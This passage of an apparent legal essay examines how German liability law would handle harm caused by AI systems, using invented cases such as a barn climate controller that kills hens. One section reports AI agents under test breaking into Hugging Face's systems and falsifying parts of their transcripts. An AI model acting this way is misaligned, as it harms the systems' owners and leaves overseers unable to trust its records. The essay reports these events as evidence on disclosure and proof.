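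The development risk defence matters more. A manufacturer is not liable for a defect that nobody could have detected given the objective state of science and technology. The developer of an AI system might argue that no known test would have revealed how the system would behave. Its own ignorance would not be enough, because the defence depends on what anyone could have detected. As long as the developer controls the system, it also has to follow new research and correct defects that become detectable. But if nobody could have detected the defect in time, the injured person bears the loss. Under the 1968 ruling, a producer could also escape liability by proving that the danger was unforeseeable, so liability without fault is closer to the old rule than its name suggests.

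Germany could have treated AI more strictly, but only within narrow limits. German law already denies the development risk defence to manufacturers of approved products containing genetically modified organisms if genetic engineering caused the defect. The federal government explains that genetic engineering may cause harm that nobody can foresee during development, and that people should still be able to claim for it. One could say the same of AI. However, the directive allows member states to keep existing exceptions to the defence in particular fields, and the bill contains none for AI.

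### What happens to the farmer's claim

The new Act would not have covered the farmer's chickens, because § 1 excludes property used only for business and she kept the flock as a business. A neighbour with six hens in the garden could claim under the Act if the same vaccine killed them. The exclusion for medicines would not bar this claim, because it applies only to medicines for people.

The Act does cover more property than its predecessor. It generally covers property that has some private use, whatever the owner was doing with it when the damage occurred. For example, the owner of a delivery van who also drives it on family trips could claim if a defective self-driving car hit it. But the Act excludes data with any professional use, even if the owner also uses it privately.

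The farmer would still have her claim under section 823(1). Section 21(2) of the bill leaves liability under other laws intact, and the German government says expressly that this includes the fault-based liability of producers. It expects such claims to matter mainly for business property, violations of personality rights and purely financial losses.

Suppose an AI system shuts off the ventilation in a poultry house and the birds suffocate. If the farmer proved that a defect arising in the producer's sphere of responsibility killed the birds, the 1968 ruling would require the producer to disprove fault. To that extent, existing German law does cover losses that product liability without fault does not.

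But she may find the defect harder to prove than her neighbour would. The government describes § 19 as tailored to product liability proceedings, and § 20 applies only to injuries that the Act covers. A farmer who can sue only under § 823 would probably have to seek evidence under § 142 and §§ 422 onwards of the Code of Civil Procedure. These rules allow courts to order disclosure, but in some respects they do not go as far as § 19. She would get help only with proving fault, without the help her neighbour would get with proving the defect. For the ventilation system, as for the broken hip insert, the defect may well be harder to prove than fault.

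The Act protects only natural persons, so companies cannot claim under it for their own losses. The businesses whose systems AI agents broke into in 2026 would have to rely on other laws. People who lose only money are in an even worse position, because § 823(1) does not protect a person's wealth as such. The 1968 rule therefore does not apply if a faulty AI system gives someone bad financial advice.

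The argument is weakest where the defendant uses an AI system but did not make it. The Act imposes liability on manufacturers and, in some circumstances, on importers, suppliers, warehousing and shipping services and online platforms. It does not cover a hospital that relies carelessly on a sound diagnostic system, or an employer that uses a recruitment system for a purpose it was not designed for. A claim against either generally depends on fault, and the 1968 ruling reversed the burden of proof only for producers. Product liability cannot replace the withdrawn proposal in claims against such users, because the product may have no defect.

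### The AI Act and inference from circumstances

Claimants not covered by the new Act might turn to § 823(2), which does not require injury to one of the interests listed in § 823(1). If German courts treat the AI Act's duties as protective statutes, as Wagner expects, someone with a purely financial loss could have a claim.

The court would have to decide whom a particular duty in the AI Act protects, and against what, much as the judges of 1968 did with the Medicines Act. Calling the Act protective as a whole would not be enough. A requirement that an AI system be accurate, for example, might protect a patient's health but not an investor's savings. The new Product Liability Act requires a similar inquiry, because a breach of safety law supports a presumption of defect only if the requirement breached was meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. Under that Act, however, the claimant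 does not also have to show fault.

Unlike product liability without fault, a claim under § 823(2) requires fault, and the BGH presumes fault from a breach only if the statute describes the required conduct in enough detail. The AI Act's logging duties are probably detailed enough, but a missing log seldom injures anyone. A breach of the vaguer duty to make a system accurate and robust is far more likely to cause harm, but the claimant may then have to prove carelessness.

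Courts can also infer a fact from the circumstances when ordinary experience points to it, which German lawyers call *Anscheinsbeweis*, or prima facie evidence. An AI system can produce a pattern like the outbreaks in the chicken case because many customers may run the same version. If the ventilation failed in five poultry houses on the night after an update, a court could reasonably infer that the update caused the failures. The presumption in § 20(2) works similarly, since under the directive's recitals, courts should look mainly at similar cases.

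If the system fails only once, or is too new for anyone to know how it typically fails, there may be no pattern on which to base an inference. An inference is also easier to defeat than a presumption, because the defendant only has to show a realistic possibility that something else caused the harm, not prove that it did. That weakness led the BGH to stop relying on inference for fault in 1968, but a business harmed by an AI system may still have to rely on an inference to prove the defect.

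## Whether the 1968 reasoning fits AI

An invented case shows how much the three sets of rules differ. On a hot night in July 2027, an AI climate controller shuts down the ventilation in a barn, and 4,000 laying hens die. The farmer bought the controller from a dealer, so she has no contract with its producer. She can show that the power was on, that the fans worked, and that they stopped because the controller sent a command. The producer had updated the software eleven days earlier. The producer's engineers search their records but cannot explain the command.

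| | 1968 ruling | Withdrawn proposal | New German Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the farmer must prove | A defect arose in the producer's sphere and killed the hens | The producer was careless, its carelessness was reasonably likely to have influenced the command, and the command killed the hens | She has no claim, because she kept the hens for business |
| What the producer must prove to escape | It was not at fault | Its carelessness did not influence the command | Nothing |
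| Who loses if the command stays unexplained | The producer, if she has proved the defect | The farmer, unless she can prove carelessness anyway | The farmer |

The 1968 ruling helps the claimant most. A barn controller that cuts off the air on a hot night looks defective whatever the reason, and the producer would then have to prove that it was not at fault. The withdrawn proposal would have added little, because the controller would probably not have counted as a high-risk system, and so she could not have used the disclosure orders to look for evidence of carelessness.

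Now suppose the barn held no hens and the heat injured a self-employed electrician who was repairing the lights. Almost nothing changes under § 823(1), because it protects health as well as property. But the electrician can also claim under the new Act, where fault is irrelevant. The shutdown was probably an obvious malfunction, so the court would presume a defect, and he could ask for the producer's logs. The producer's best remaining defence would be that nobody could have detected the defect.

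If the same shutdown had killed the hens and injured the electrician, his lawsuit might lead to the disclosure of the logs the farmer needed. But the court could classify them as confidential, and he could not then pass them on to her. Neither can see what happens inside the producer's business, which was the judges' reason for helping the chicken farmer in 1968. The new Act nevertheless gives them different help because he was injured and she lost hens.

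### Which part of the case is hardest to prove

The 1968 rule shifts only the burden of proving fault. It does little for people harmed by AI if their claims usually fail before fault is considered, because they cannot prove a defect or a causal link, as in the hip patient's case.

*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) gives this objection its most detailed support. The researchers, who worked at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, invented three accidents to find out what an expert witness could prove. The accidents involved technology that was close to market and worked with little human involvement. The victims were uninsured bystanders who had no contract with the companies. The researchers also assumed that the defendant would cooperate and hand over its documentation, training data and logs.

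In one example, a street-cleaning robot hits a baby stroller parked in front of a similarly coloured advertising banner. An expert might find that the stroller was missing from the robot's list of detected objects and rule out interference with the sensors. That could be prima facie evidence. But the stroller's brake might have been off, letting it roll into the robot's path, and the same robot might have stopped in slightly different light.

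In another example, a delivery drone hits a child who runs towards it as it lands. If the drone kept a list of obstacles, an expert could tell whether it had missed the child or had detected him but failed to avoid him. If a single model turned the sensor readings straight into commands to the rotors, there would be no such list, and the expert might find only correlations. The last example is a school robot that adapts to the autistic children it works with. It might hit a child with darker skin whom its cameras failed to detect, or another child might become addicted to its company. The more the robot has adapted, the more easily its maker can argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do.

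The researchers concluded that even an expert with full access might be unable to establish a clear causal link. They wanted the law to ease the burden of proof but did not specify how.

They chose their cases to illustrate the difficulty, so the cases are not evidence of how often claims would fail. They also assumed that the victim would sue the supplier of an AI component and have to examine the component's inner workings. They asked their expert to trace a particular input through the model to a particular output, which a claimant does not have to do to prove a defect. A cleaning robot that drives into a parked stroller is not safe enough for a pedestrian street, whichever part of it failed. Showing that the robot would have stopped in better light would hardly help the maker, because the light on streets varies.

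The harder question in the stroller case may be whether anyone was careless. One possible cause the researchers list is an update that made the robot ignore doubtful obstacles, because earlier versions had detected too many and left parts of the street dirty. Whether that trade-off was reasonable is a question of fault, and under the 1968 rule the producer would have to prove that it was. So the objection is right about cases where the failure itself is in doubt, such as a tumour that a good system might also have missed. It is much weaker in the barn case, where the failure is clear and only its cause is unknown.

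### Whether the producer really knows more

The judges of 1968 thought a producer was better able to explain what had happened in its own factory. An AI company may be unable to explain its own model. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey reported on 3 December 2026 that the team studying how models work internally at the AI company Anthropic had moved away from trying to understand them fully, towards research that could improve safety within about 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely had proven difficult. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, according to Smith and colleagues' *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

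Some researchers are more hopeful. The company Goodfire reported in 2026 that the individual units inside language models are easier to interpret than previously assumed. The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the work but points out that outsiders cannot tell whether it applies to commercial models whose design is secret.

The vaccine maker in the 1968 case did not know how the bacteria had got into its bottles, and nobody ever found out. The court made the company bear that uncertainty because the cause lay in its sphere. An AI producer that knows no more than the claimant about the cause of a defect is in a similar position, though making it explain the defect can look like a penalty for building something complicated.

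A producer can also know a great deal about a system without understanding the model inside it, including what commands the system sent, what data went into training, which tests the engineers ran and what they changed in the last update. Those facts matter most when a court decides whether the company was careful. The vaccine company lost over a steriliser without a gauge and an outdated way of filling bottles, and both could be criticised without a theory of how viruses reactivate.

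An incident in July 2026 shows how much outsiders can learn from such records, and how far they depend on the company for them. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not know about the break-in while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Afterwards it let in three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and the company shared over a thousand transcripts of what the agents had done and written. From these the researchers worked out the order of events, how the agents had cooperated and what the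 agents were trying to achieve.

The researchers reconstructed the events without a complete account of the model's mechanisms. Their work is good evidence for disclosure orders, because a company that had noticed nothing at the time still held the records they needed. But claimants can't rely on a company's goodwill for such access, and a farmer whose hens had died could not expect to be invited to examine its records. Even with the researchers, OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, although they wrote that, apart from the removals they noted, it had taken out nothing important to their conclusions.

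Logs also have limits. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents' written reasoning had also helped to explain their conduct, but such reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A barn controller might not write out any reasoning.

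Disclosure is therefore not enough. A company that hands over an incomplete or corrupted log may have fully obeyed the court's order, and with disclosure alone, any remaining doubt would count against the claimant. Under the 1968 rule, once she had proved the defect, doubt about how it arose would count against the company that designed the logging.

### In whose sphere the cause lies

The vaccine maker's sphere of control was easy to define because the company filled the bottles and then lost control of them. But an AI system may keep changing after the sale, and several companies may change it.

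If the producer's own update made the barn controller stop the fans, the cause lies in the producer's sphere as clearly as the bacteria lay in the vaccine maker's. Wagner, writing about the draft of the 2024 directive, sensibly argues that courts should judge only the update by the standards of its release date, and unchanged hardware by the standards of the day it went on sale.

Other causes are harder to assign to one party's sphere. In the stroller case, Fernández Llorca and colleagues list a supplier that failed to send a correction in time, an operator that failed to install it, a remote supervisor who was not watching properly, and vandals who put stickers on the banner to confuse the robot's cameras. If the farmer had put off installing a corrected version for weeks, part of the cause would lie in her own sphere, and the 1968 reasoning would not help her with that part.

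Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data, creates a worse problem. Suppose the dealer had fine-tuned the controller on records from local farms. The producer could argue that the original worked, and the dealer could argue that the flaw was there when it bought the system. The farmer might be certain that the controller was defective but unable to prove in whose sphere the defect arose.

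German case law has a partial answer. In the float switch case, the machine's maker had to disprove fault even assuming that another firm had supplied the switch. In the fertiliser case, a firm that had made a new product out of waste had the duties of a producer. A dealer that fine-tunes a controller and sells it as its own product could well be in the same position, and would then have to answer for the model it bought in. To claim against the original developer, the farmer would still have to show where the defect arose. A court could help her by following the bottle cases, in which the burden passed to a bottler that had failed to check its bottles before they left. It could likewise shift the burden to a developer that released a version without testing it, although that would extend the rule from bottles to software.

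The electrician would have an easier time under the new Act, because several companies can be liable to him for the full amount. Someone must still decide who counts as the manufacturer of an altered product. The justice ministry's 2025 draft dealt with substantial changes made without the manufacturer's *Einverständnis*, or agreement. The digital industry association Bitkom objected, in *Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025), that this is not a legal term, and asked for the directive's own wording about authorisation and consent. Many developers release AI models for others to adapt, and which company pays could depend on whether a general permission to fine-tune counts as consent to a particular change.

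When another firm runs part of the system, Wagner would look at who connected that part. He thinks the maker of a navigation system should be liable for errors in its cloud-based maps, but a smartphone maker should not be liable for apps the user installs. By that test, the controller's producer would be liable to the electrician for a faulty weather service it had built in, but not for a feed-planning app the farmer had added herself.

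### What easier proof costs

The insurers' association GDV predicts that the new Act will make lawsuits more frequent, longer and more complex, partly because it introduces so many vague new terms. It expects costs to rise significantly for companies and their liability insurers. DIHK says companies will have to prepare elaborate documentation to protect themselves against fishing for evidence. In an entry in the Lobbyregister des Deutschen Bundestages (2026), the industry federation BDI warns of abusive claims and wants courts to read the new rules narrowly so that companies can still innovate and compete.

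These organisations represent the companies and insurers that would pay, so they are well informed but not neutral. Their complaints are mostly about disclosure and the Act's wider scope rather than the 1968 rule.

The available figures do not settle much. The German government estimates that disclosure will cost only €26 a request. Even if each of the roughly 1,000 requests it expects a year cost a company €10,000 on average, the total would be only €10 million a year for all products, not just AI. Damages would come on top of that, but they are a different kind of cost. The hens are dead whether or not the producer pays, so the law only decides who bears the loss.

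The main concern for innovation is that the prospect of paying claims might stop companies from developing useful systems. Neither that estimate nor the Commission's forecast of a larger AI market measures whether this would happen. The fear may be justified for a small company that one large claim could ruin. As a general argument against the 1968 rule, it is still a prediction, and German industry's long experience with the rule does not obviously support it.

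A better objection is that the reversal's effect depends on what a producer must prove to clear itself. If no evidence is ever enough, the reversal already works as strict liability, and the parties waste money arguing about fault. If a producer can always clear itself by showing that it ran the industry's standard tests, victims gain nothing, because any competent producer will have run them.

The 1968 court asked which improvements had been affordable and technically possible. That standard is harder to apply to AI, because an AI climate controller can face countless combinations of weather, sensor faults and flock sizes, and after an accident an expert can nearly always think of one more test that would have caught the problem. A court that held every missing test against the producer would come close to imposing strict liability. Under the 2009 airbag judgment, however, a producer is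 not liable for a defect that nobody could have detected at the time of sale.

*The European AI Liability Directives* (Hacker, 2023) proposes safe harbours, which are standards that protect a company from liability if it meets them. It recommends that lawmakers define these standards in numbers as far as possible, so producers would know what they have to meet. But a low threshold would bring back the problem of standard tests that clear everyone, and because AI changes so fast, a threshold could become too low within a year of its adoption.

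### Strict liability for operation

Lawmakers could avoid the argument about fault by making whoever operates a dangerous AI system pay for the harm it does. Strict liability for operation rests on the idea that someone who is allowed to expose others to a danger for their own benefit should bear the loss if that danger causes harm. Unlike the rule Diederichsen wanted in 1967, it does not require a defect. The injured person has to prove only that the risk from the operator's activity caused the injury.

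German law already works this way for some uses of AI. The keeper of a car is strictly liable for road accidents, and Wagner notes that the rule applies equally when an algorithm is driving. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car can claim from its keeper without having to show why the software failed to brake. The legislature has added such rules one danger at a time, including for aircraft and for large installations that affect the environment. It was still doing so in 2026, when the Bundestag was due to vote in July on a government bill that would make the keepers of electric scooters liable. The bill was meant to make claims easier for people hurt in accidents, according to Hausding's *Regelung für Schadensersatzansprüche bei Unfällen mit E-Rollern* (2026).

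The best reason to extend the approach is that it moves the difficult questions of proof away from the victim. As Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out, an operator that has to pay would very probably try to recover the money from the companies that supplied the system. Proving a defect would then fall to a business with a contract, access to the system and probably an insurer, and the victim would already have been compensated. Strict liability also gives operators a reason to use a risky system less, which a duty to take care does not.

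Hacker would limit it to high-risk systems that ought not to cause harm at all, such as self-driving cars and medical AI. For systems such as credit scoring, which are supposed to turn some people down, he would have courts presume a defect and a causal link and let the company rebut both. He would also apply only these presumptions to small companies and less risky systems.

The European Parliament adopted a plan for strict liability in October 2020. Its rapporteur, Axel Voss, was still among the members pointing to gaps in the law six years later. The plan applied a version of Germany's liability rules for motor vehicles to all high-risk AI systems. It covered the "frontend operator", who controlled the system and benefited from it, and the "backend operator", usually the manufacturer if it went on supplying data and services. The EU's product liability rules were to take priority in claims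 against backend operators, and scholars disagreed about whether victims could still bring any claim against those operators under the plan.

Wagner hoped that Parliament's approach would "remain buried". In his view, liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm. A person riding in a self-driving car has no more influence over it than a passenger has over a bus, so making that person pay will not make the car safer. The manufacturer can improve the system, and liability for defects gives it a reason to do so. The manufacturer can also charge heavy users more, as motor insurers do, which discourages excessive use without making the operator liable.

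This argument is persuasive about cars but less so about operators who make real choices. In the drone case, the delivery company has to check the wind, light, battery and landing site before each flight. German law treats its drone as an aircraft, so the company would already have to compensate the child without proof of carelessness. Wagner would answer that operators not covered by such a rule are liable if they are careless, but the injured person ordinarily has to prove carelessness, and the 1968 ruling does not help against an operator. His argument also depends on manufacturers having to pay for the harm their defects cause. If victims cannot prove the defect, the manufacturer pays nothing and has less reason to improve its product.

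In the barn, the farmer is the operator. If strict liability covered climate controllers, she would have to compensate the electrician even though she knew nothing about the software and could not have prevented the shutdown. To recover that money from the producer, or to get any compensation for her hens, she would ordinarily still have to prove a defect.
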